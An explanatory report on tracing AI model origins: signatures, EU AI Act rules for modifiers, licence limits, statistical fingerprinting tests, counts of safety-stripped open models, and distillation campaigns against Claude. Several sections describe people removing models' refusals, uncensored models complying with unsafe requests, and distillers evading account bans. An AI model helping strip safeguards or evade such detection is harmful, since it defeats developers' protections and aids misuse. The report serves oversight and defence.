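Nvidia has gone furthest in signing its models. Since March 2025 it has signed every one of its own models published in NGC, its online catalogue, with a separate signature for each version. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

Google has tested automatic signing. The OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. The site signed each model on upload, using the identity of the uploader's account, and showed visitors whether the signature was valid. Publishers didn't have to do anything extra, which matters because many don't even write a model card. The system would also make it harder for a fake account to pass off its model as Meta's.

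No one seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face. The known examples show that large companies can sign models easily, but they don't show that signing is common among the individuals who make most derivatives.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to keep some records. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider must document how it designed and trained the model, including the data, computing and energy it used, and show this to the authorities on request. It must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and give information to companies that build on the model.

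Providers of free, open-source models don't have to produce the first two sets of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission reasons that publishing the weights and architecture already makes a model fairly transparent. The exemption is sensible for honest developers, but it covers many of the models that anyone can modify.

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model might also count as a provider. The Act doesn't specify when, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, a change meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

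For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 1,000 H100 chips about 96 days. A law firm that used 10²³ operations, 1% of the original, to fine-tune the model on contracts would not become a provider, but a company that used 4 × 10²⁴ would. The company would only have to document its own changes and new data, unless the original model was already classified as posing systemic risk. In that case, it would also have to notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risks.

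If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original took and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Suppose the original took 5 × 10²⁴ operations and isn't classified as posing systemic risk. A modifier who knew this could use about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations before becoming a provider, about 50 times the 3.3 × 10²² allowed to one who didn't. A developer that keeps the figure secret can therefore create extra duties for modifiers.

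The European Commission (2025) chose a relative limit because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more computing. It acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach the limit but expected more to do so over time.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the change matters for misuse, because removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the computing used to train the original. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that such a change significantly increases systemic risk. But in its FAQ, the Commission presents that figure as the point at which modifiers become providers, and says most fine-tuning won't reach it. The guidelines also aren't legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

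The rules may also change. In June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to amendments that simplify parts of the AI rules, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The one-third test is in the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a newer FAQ in which responsibility may depend on both the size of the change and how much control the modifier has over the resulting system.

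The EU has only just started enforcing its rules on AI models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers should improve established companies' records, but they are much less of a threat to someone who uploads a modified model under a false name.

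### Can a licence forbid misuse?

Many developers also publish their models with licences that prohibit harmful uses. For example, the licence for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, forbids using it to harass others. But in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that American courts would enforce many of these restrictions.

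Their argument starts with copyright. An open licence normally works because copying a protected work without permission is illegal, so the owner can attach conditions to the permission. But copyright doesn't protect purely functional things, and model weights are probably functional because they are numbers a computer uses to turn inputs into outputs. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people may not need permission to copy them.

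A developer could instead argue that the user broke a contract. Some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows, while others might. Even an enforceable contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The licence changes that Laufer and colleagues found make this problem worse. If somebody fine-tunes a Gemma model and publishes it under the MIT licence, the next user may never have agreed to Google's restrictions.

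As of 2024, no developer had sued anyone for breaking its terms, either for damages or for an order to stop, although some had suspended accounts. People had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent, which Henderson and Lemley considered a perfect test case for enforcing such terms. Legal costs can't fully explain the lack of lawsuits, because some of these developers are among the world's largest companies. A case did reach court, but the San Francisco City Attorney brought it, against the owners of websites that misused open models.

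Licences still have some value. A company that wants to avoid legal trouble will probably follow them, and a developer that runs a closed model can close a user's account without going to court. The Commission's guidelines also allow an open-source licence to include proportionate safety restrictions without losing its exemption.

Henderson and Lemley prefer laws that ban harmful uses directly, partly because private restrictions can also discourage good-faith research. A law against making abusive images applies to everyone, including people who never saw a model's licence. California's AI Transparency Act tries to combine licence terms with direct legal duties. Developers must include a licence term that keeps hidden labels on generated content, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that somebody has disabled the labels. Once the licence is revoked, the Act itself requires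 that person to stop using the system.

### Who benefits from the records?

Signatures protect users who check them from one kind of misuse, in which an attacker tricks a victim into using a harmful model. The protection holds even if the attacker has hacked the download site. But a fraudster who wants a harmful model can ignore the signatures.

Police who find a model on a suspect's computer can use published hashes to identify an exact copy within minutes. But hashes can't match modified files, so they are little help in finding related models. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) still lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful open-weight models as a research priority.

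Tags can help a hosting site find related models. If IBM discovered a serious flaw in Granite 3.1, Hugging Face could use the family tree to warn the makers of all 146 declared derivatives. The warning would not reach makers who had left out the tag, and a person who uploads a model for fraud or abuse has good reason to leave it out. The site could refuse models without a declared parent, but uploaders could then name a false parent or say they had trained the model from scratch. To detect these false claims, the site would need statistical tests that compare the models themselves.

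## Can a model's origin be worked out when nobody declares it?

Investigators can often identify a model's parent from the model's weights or answers, even if the publisher has hidden its origin. They can look for marks that the parent's developer planted before release, or for traces that training leaves in every model. What they need depends on which kind of evidence they use.

| Evidence | What the investigator needs | Must the developer prepare it before release? |
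|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | The suspect model's answers and a list of secret questions | Yes |
| Planted pattern in the weights | The suspect model's weights and a secret key | Yes |
| Natural similarity between answers | Answers from the suspect, its possible parents and unrelated models | No |
| Natural similarity between weights | The weights of both models, or measurements taken from them | No |

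### Marks planted before release

A developer can mark a model by training it to give a secret reply to an unusual question. If a company plants ten such questions and chooses each reply at random from 1,000 possibilities, an unrelated model has about a one in eight million chance of getting three or more right. The company could then recognise a copy through an ordinary chat window, even if later training had removed seven of the ten marks. But it would have to give the list of questions and replies to somebody independent before release. Otherwise it could search a rival's model for odd replies and pretend to have planted them.

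Developers can also hide a pattern in the weights themselves, for example in how they round the numbers when compressing a model. An investigator needs the model file to find the pattern, so this doesn't help with models available only through a service. Planting marks during training is expensive and can make the model worse, according to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

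Further training can also make marks fade. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) and *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) both give this as a reason to rely on natural traces instead. Another reason is that nobody can add a mark to copies already downloaded.

### Comparing what two models answer

A fine-tuned model usually still answers much as its parent does. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test that needs only the models' answers. It works as follows:

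1. The investigator chooses a suspected parent and several control models, which do similar work to the parent but can't be ancestors of the model under test. If the suspected parent writes computer code in French, the best controls are other French coding models.
2. The investigator collects unfinished sentences. Nikolić and colleagues had five language models write sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". They avoided openings like "To be or not to", because almost any model would continue them in the same way.
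3. Each model continues every sentence, and the investigator records only the first token, which is a word or part of a word.
4. The investigator calculates how often the model under test agrees with the suspected parent, and how often it agrees with each control.
5. A hypothesis test shows whether the agreement with the parent is higher than the agreement with every control by more than luck would explain.

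If *f* is the suspected parent, *g* is the model under test and there are *T* sentences, their agreement is

μ = (1/*T*) × Σ 1[*f*(*x*ⱼ) = *g*(*x*ⱼ)]

The bracket is 1 when both models continue sentence *x*ⱼ with the same token and 0 otherwise, so μ is the share of sentences on which they agree. The agreement with control *i* is μᵢ.

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models often agree too. The investigator therefore starts from the assumption that μ is no higher than μᵢ and uses a z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions:

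*z* = (μ − μᵢ) ÷ √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*)

Here *p* is the average of μ and μᵢ. A larger *z* gives a smaller p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the two true rates were equal.

Testing against more controls makes a false result by chance more likely, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction to keep the overall risk at 5%. With *m* controls, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/*m*, the next no more than 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The investigator reports a match only if every comparison passes.

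Suppose a start-up says that it trained a model from scratch, but the model agrees with a well-known open model on 520 of 1,000 sentences. Three controls give these results:

| Control | Agreement with the start-up's model | *z* | p-value | Limit | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 of 1,000 | 6.29 | 0.0000000002 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| B | 410 of 1,000 | 4.93 | 0.0000004 | 0.025 | Yes |
| C | 450 of 1,000 | 3.13 | 0.0009 | 0.05 | Yes |

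All three pass, so the investigator reports a match. Suppose a fourth control agrees on 500 sentences. The gap is then only 20 sentences and the p-value is 0.19, so the investigator can no longer report a match. But if the investigator used 4,000 sentences and the percentages stayed the same, the p-value would fall to 0.037 and the investigator would report a match again. With enough sentences, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, whether or not it comes from shared ancestry.

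Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections of Hugging Face models, more than 600 in total, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters each. They didn't name a suspected parent in advance, so the test had to pick the most similar model from the whole list. With 3,000 sentences, precision (the share of reported matches that were right) was 90–95%, and recall (the share of real descendants that the test found) was 80–90%. With 1,000 sentences, precision was higher, at 99% for one collection and 94% for the other, but recall for the second collection was only 68%.

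The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% in the collection of larger, general-purpose models and to below 10% in the other collection, which included medical and coding models. If every control is a general chatbot, any two medical models will look related.

When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%. That is encouraging for disputes about a particular pair of models, but the researchers picked the false candidates at random. In a real dispute, people usually suspect a model because it already resembles another, so a mistake is more likely. The true parentage of some models in the second collection was also uncertain, because their publishers hadn't declared it and the researchers had to infer it from names, descriptions or similar weights.

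### Models with several ancestors

A model can have a parent and a grandparent, or several parents if somebody merged their weights. A test that picks the single best match will miss the others. Qiu and colleagues' Model Provenance Set method produces a list of likely ancestors instead:

1. The investigator measures how far each candidate's answers are from those of the model under test, sentence by sentence.
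2. The investigator finds the closest candidate and calculates how much closer it is than the average candidate.
3. A computer shuffles the distances among the candidates 1,000 times and counts how often luck alone produces a gap at least as large.
4. If that happens in no more than 5% of the shuffles, the closest candidate goes on the list of ancestors, and the investigator repeats the test with the rest.
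5. The process stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

Suppose there are five candidates. One disagrees with the model under test on 48% of sentences, another on 52%, and the other three on about 67%. The first two rounds add the 48% and 52% models to the list of likely ancestors. The remaining three have similar rates, so the process stops there.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. If *M*\* is the set of true ancestors, *M̂* is the list and α is the accepted error rate, then with enough sentences

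Pr(*M*\* ⊆ *M̂*) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 5%, the list should therefore include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time, but it can also include unrelated models. The proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates whose answers are closest to those of the model under test. In reality, a grandparent's answers are usually further away than a parent's, and they could be further away than those of an unrelated model trained on similar data. The guarantee therefore covers a model's actual ancestors only when their answers are the closest.

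The experiments used 455 models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. With 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the list averaged 2.1 models and contained both ancestors 96% of the time. Comparing the first token worked well for parents, while comparing the meaning of the answers worked better for grandparents.

Qiu and colleagues also compared their method with older ones that test each candidate separately. When no candidate was a true parent, the older methods made more false accusations as the number of candidates grew, while the new method stayed fairly stable. However, the new method needs many more answers than the older ones. The researchers used about 100,000 sentences, and results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000. Writing the sentences cost only about $22, but a company that suspected it was being investigated could block an account that sent so many.

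### Reading the weights directly

If the weights are public, an investigator can examine them instead of relying on the model's answers. Yoon and colleagues use a simple measurement of a model's attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another. They calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each layer, which shows how spread out the numbers are. They plot these values as a curve from the first layer to the last, then calculate the correlation between two models' curves. A correlation of 1 means that the curves rise and fall together exactly.

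Suppose a model has four layers with spreads of 0.020, 0.024, 0.031 and 0.027. After fine-tuning, the spreads are 0.021, 0.024, 0.032 and 0.028, which gives a correlation of 0.995 with the original. An unrelated model with spreads of 0.024, 0.030, 0.029 and 0.025 has a correlation of 0.49. Real models have dozens of layers, so a close match is much less likely to be chance than it is with four.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combines this measurement with three others in a free tool. One of them compares weights at the same positions in both models. For a compressed copy of the open model Mistral 7B, this gave a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool downloads 100–300 MB of a model whose full file might be 15 GB, and takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. It reports a match if the estimated probability is at least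 0.90. From 0.50 to 0.90, it gives no firm verdict, because the developers think a false accusation is worse than a missed match.

The developers tested the tool on 13 models whose parents the publishing organisations had documented. It identified all 13 parents correctly, and none of 107 comparisons between models from different families produced a false match. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66. The developers left two harder cases out of these scores. One was SOLAR-10.7B, which its makers built by expanding a model from 32 layers to 48. The tool found no match for it because it can't yet line up models with different numbers of layers.

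The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Most merging methods roughly take a weighted average of the parents' weights. If a weight is 10 in one parent, 20 in the other and 13 in the merged model, the mixture is 70% of the first parent and 30% of the second, since 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. The tool finds the mixture that best fits about half a million sampled weights. For Monarch-7B, whose published proportions were 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

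The investigator has to give the tool a list of possible parent models. If the true parent is missing, the tool may attribute the model's origin to several more distant relatives. It also did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge, even though its estimates were right, because the evidence didn't meet its threshold.

### Did Huawei copy Alibaba's model?

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model it said it had trained from scratch. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the model process each token. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI published Yoon and colleagues' analysis on GitHub, accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

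The main evidence was the spread of the attention weights. The curves showing this spread for Huawei's model and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. Unlike Huawei's model, Qwen2.5-14B isn't a mixture of experts, but developers can convert an ordinary model into one by copying parts of it and training it further, and the curves had remained similar in a known case of this. Zhang (2025) reported in TMTPost that the accusers had also found a copyright notice in Huawei's code naming Alibaba's Qwen team.

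Huawei denied the accusation the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Huawei's research division said it had developed Pangu independently, not by further training another company's model. Huawei said it had made important innovations in the design and trained the model on its own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei also said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse another company's code without using its weights.

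The correlation is harder to explain, but it isn't conclusive. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9 without one being a copy of the other, so 0.927 was only slightly above the highest of these. Twelve models are also a small sample for deciding what is normal. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later tested the same measurement on more than 110 pairs of models. Models that shared a base scored high, but the scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. The measurement is therefore good for detecting shared ancestry but less reliable for explaining weaker similarities.

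The Decoder reported that the accusers' analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could repeat the calculations during the dispute. Repeating them could have confirmed the correlation, but not what caused it. Saved copies of Pangu from the beginning of its training would be much better evidence, because they would show whether the weights started as random numbers or as Qwen's.

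A South Korean dispute shows how useful such records can be. On 1 January 2026, the head of an AI start-up accused another company, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the accusation relied on a 96.8% similarity in certain parts of the LayerNorm parameters, a small set of weights that keep a model's internal signals at a suitable scale. Digital Today reported that Upstage was competing in a government programme that required models trained from scratch, and that the first results were due that month.

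Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed its full training record, and the dispute was soon settled. *solar vs glm*, an analysis of the two models, concluded that LayerNorm parameters alone can't show whether one model comes from another. A similarity of 96.8% means little without a comparison to unrelated models.

### What can hide or imitate a family link?

Long further training is the most obvious way to obscure a model's origin. Nikolić and colleagues expect their test to miss heavily changed models, although changes on that scale can cost nearly as much as training a new model. Traces in the weights seem to last longer. Two of the models in Bin Adil and Aamir's test, CodeLlama and a coding version of Qwen, had gone through substantial further training, and both still scored about 0.98 or more. Yoon and colleagues argue that the traces can survive training on 13 trillion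 tokens, but their example is Pangu, so the argument holds only if their accusation is true.

Merging also hides links between models. The modelDNA tool detects a possible merge only when the parent models come from different families. If all the parents are fine-tuned versions of Mistral, for example, the tool identifies the Mistral family but doesn't detect that the model was merged.

It is also unclear how well the answer-based tests work on large models. None of the models in the two main studies had more than about 4 billion parameters, while the best open-weight models have hundreds of billions. Large models may agree with one another more often simply because they are all good at predicting text. That would raise a tested model's agreement with the controls and make its real parent harder to identify.

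Unrelated models can look related because they were trained on similar data. Two companies might train medical models on the same journals, for example, and the models might then give the same answers. Using unrelated models from the same field as controls reduces this problem but can't remove it, especially when few such models exist. If a control secretly descends from the suspected parent, the test can miss a real descendant, because the descendant's similarity to the parent will look normal.

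All these results come from models whose makers weren't trying to defeat the test. Nikolić and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate evasion from their study, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge published attacks that defeat methods once thought robust. Methods that compare weights also can't detect distillation, because a distilled model copies the original model's answers, not its weights. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent, particularly if its maker had a reason to hide its origin.

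### Screening a million models

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026, and research cited by Bin Adil and Aamir found that more than 60% of the models on the site had no documented parent. Checking a million of them would be practical, since 100 computers could finish in about two weeks at two minutes per model, but dealing with the false matches would be much harder.

Suppose a developer finds a serious flaw in one of its open models, and 10,000 of a million models are undeclared descendants of that model. A test with 85% recall would find 8,500 of them. If the test also had 95% specificity, it would wrongly flag 5% of the 990,000 unrelated models, or 49,500. Only 8,500 of the 58,000 flagged models, about 15%, would be descendants.

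| Secret descendants among 1 million models | Specificity | Real matches | False matches | Share of matches that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 8,500 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 850 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 8,500 | 990 | 90% |

This doesn't contradict the 90–95% precision that Nikolić and colleagues found, because most of the models in their collections descended from another model on the list, which left fewer chances for a false match. The 5% error rate in their hypothesis test accounts for chance in the choice of sentences, but not for models that are similar because they learned from the same data, so it isn't the same as 95% specificity.

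The modelDNA tool made no false matches in 107 comparisons, but that is too few to show that it could screen a million models. A test that wrongly flagged 2.8% of unrelated models would still have about a 5% chance of making no false matches in 107 independent comparisons. With that 2.8% error rate, it would flag nearly 28,000 unrelated models among the million.

A host could run a second test on the 58,000 flagged models. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 7,200 real descendants and 2,500 unrelated models would still be flagged, so about three-quarters of the matches would be correct. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because unrelated models trained on the same data may look related in both tests. Combining a test that compares models' answers with one that compares their weights should help more than running two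 similar tests.

### What a match lets people do

Most hosts could use a match as a reason to look more closely. Hugging Face, for example, could ask the uploader to explain the similarity, add a "probable parent" label or warn users about a flaw in the parent model. These steps do little harm if the match is wrong. Removing a model or closing an account can do much more, so a person should first check the evidence and give the uploader a chance to reply. Hosts should also treat a false statement about a model's parent differently from a missing one. The parent tag is optional, so the modelDNA tool flags a model as inconsistent only if its publisher has named a parent and the weights are strong evidence against that claim.

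A developer could use the tests to find undeclared versions of its model and tell their makers about a security problem. It could also ask a suspected copier for training records, as the Upstage case suggests. If the copier offered its model only through a service, the developer could still compare the two models' answers, but it would need the copier's cooperation or a court's help to examine the weights.

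In court, a match could support a claim that a company lied about training a model from scratch. An expert witness would have to explain which unrelated models the test used for comparison and how often it makes mistakes. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model, which is about as much as such a test can show alone. Training records, contracts and emails could help a judge decide what happened.

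A developer who proves that another model was derived from its own might still lose in court. Many open licences allow people to modify a model, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects weights at all. The law is also uncertain about training one model on another's answers, and Karim (2026) suggests in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that this may not infringe copyright. The developer might therefore have a stronger case if the copier had broken a contract or misled customers about where the model came from.

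## Does tracing help once a model has been stripped of safeguards or copied?

People can get a model's abilities without its developer's safeguards in two main ways. Somebody can download an open-weight model and remove its trained refusals, or a company can train its own model on a closed model's answers. People who strip open models usually advertise this, so the stripped models are easy to trace, but they are almost impossible to recall. Companies that copy closed models hide it, so the developer has to find them through its account records.

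### How common are safety-stripped models?

Much of the evidence comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by an AI security company of models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms that publishers use for such models, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific publishers had uploaded. This gave them 17,727 candidates. They had GPT-5 sort these and discarded 30% as irrelevant, which left 12,360 uploads:

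- 3,471 original safety-stripped models
- 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which run on smaller machines
- 547 merged models
- 178 malicious training datasets

These figures are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The researchers counted uploads, some of which may contain the same weights. They also searched only Hugging Face, and a keyword search misses any model whose publisher doesn't advertise it as uncensored.

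Models described as uncensored may still not answer every request. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

Until October 2025, people published about 89 original stripped models a month. Then a tool appeared that automated most of the work, and over the next four and a half months the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of people or groups making them grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. Stripping a model used to take some technical knowledge, but now it takes very little.

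Most of the uploaded models come from a few families. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the uploads, Google's Gemma for about 10% and Mistral's models for about 9%. The share based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since been between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen because it is popular and easy to get, not because it is Chinese. About 41% of the uploaded models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop.

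### Why the copies matter more than the originals

The people who strip models of safeguards are mostly not the people who copy them. Sixty-one percent of those who strip models published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. They seem to work without an agreement with the people who stripped the models, and some take requests from users.

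Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but popular models have many more. One producer published 192 originals, and other people made about 1,800 copies of them. If Hugging Face removed all 192 originals, anyone could still download the copies. If it removed the copies too, people could still get the models from other sites or from someone who had already downloaded them.

One of the other sites is Ollama, a separate registry where people can install a model with a single command. 10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a stripped model. Ollama appeared in the instructions for 43% of them, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models, Dolphin, powered 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default.

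The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the automated tool appeared, at about the time Ollama became easier to use. This suggests that misuse depends more on how easily people can install a stripped model than on how many such models exist, although the timing could be a coincidence.

The researchers classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could have legitimate or harmful uses. Chatbots were the largest group overall, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing software at 16% each.

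These figures count what people have built, but don't measure how much harm it has done. GitHub users can give a project a star to show interest, and the 1,643 applications had a total of about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each. Many were probably small personal projects that few other people ran. But a criminal who builds a useful tool has little reason to publish it, so the most harmful applications may not be on GitHub.

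### What can a host do with a family tree?

A host that knows which models descend from a model stripped of its safeguards can warn people who download them, label them, hide them from its search results or remove them.

10a Labs could identify the foundation model behind about 94% of the uploaded stripped models, whereas most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Publishers want people to find their stripped models, so they usually put the original's name in the title. The search method also favoured models with informative descriptions. If hosts removed every model with "uncensored" in its name, publishers could stop using the word, and hosts would have to rely on statistical tests of the models' weights or answers.

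The study mentions one removal, of an account called Triangle104 that had published 936 compressed copies, about 11% of the total, and specialised in models with uncensored labels. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. 10a Labs doesn't explain whether the site or the owner removed them, so the case reveals little about how the site applies its rules. It does show that removing one account achieves little by itself, since other accounts still offered copies of many of the same models.

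Removing the three largest copying accounts would have a bigger effect, at least for a while. However, one of them had published more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them ordinary, and closing it would deprive thousands of people of a useful source of compressed models. Removing individual models would do less damage, but hosts would have to decide which ones to remove.

That decision is difficult because a model's page rarely shows what people will do with it. A ban on all safety-stripped models would be easy to apply but would affect novelists and security testers, whose legitimate requests ordinary models often refuse. Banning only malicious models would miss most of them, because the same file can power a malware generator or a document reader. 10a Labs found that an application's purpose is much clearer than a model's, so GitHub may be better placed than Hugging Face to act against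 tools clearly built for crime.

Businesses are easier to regulate than anonymous accounts. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model that reportedly refused only 2.2% of requests. Other people published 73 copies of it. A government can't easily stop people from copying the model, but it could require a company with customers and a bank account to keep records or check who its users are.

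Labels and warnings do little to stop a fraudster, who may even use them to find a suitable model. They mainly help honest developers. For example, a school that wanted a homework assistant could use them to avoid a model whose refusals someone had removed two generations earlier.

### How a developer notices distillation

Distilling a closed model takes huge numbers of requests. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and a single request looks the same whether the purpose is legitimate or not.

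Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request could easily come from a real analyst. But if 500 accounts each send 40 slightly different versions, the developer receives 20,000 requests aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic looks for such patterns and then tries to identify the organisation behind them:

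1. Classifiers flag requests that seem designed to produce training data, especially ones that try to obtain the model's reasoning.
2. Investigators look for links between the accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical timing or related internet addresses.
3. They compare this information with what is known about possible culprits. In one case, details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models.
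4. Anthropic blocks the requests and bans the whole group of accounts, so that the organisation can't carry on with the ones that nobody had flagged.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies usually reach it through resellers, which open thousands of accounts with false identities or stolen cards. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group.

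Some companies get a model's answers without using accounts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from intermediaries that had saved them. The requests were real users' genuine questions, so there was no unusual pattern to find.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

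In September Anthropic accused seven companies and gave totals for five of them. The averages below are each total divided by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
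| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers to those customers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

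The totals also depend on which accounts Anthropic links to which company. In June it told the US Senate that Alibaba had used 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). If that figure were complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges between May and July would have taken place in July, an average of about 3.9 million a day. But Anthropic puts Alibaba's peak at just under 3 million a day, so it must have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing to the Senate, or counted exchanges differently.

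American agencies have made similar accusations. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September, names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe that these companies have been distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. They advise American developers to monitor accounts for unusual use, share information and subtly change the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

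Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mistake makes the list's details less reliable.

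At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### How the accused replied

None of the three companies accused in February had replied by the time TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot responded in July, after rumours that it had used distillation to build its new open-weight model, Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said that K3's performance came from original changes to the model's architecture. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, adds that even Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who criticised K3's release, accepted that distillation couldn't account for the model's performance.

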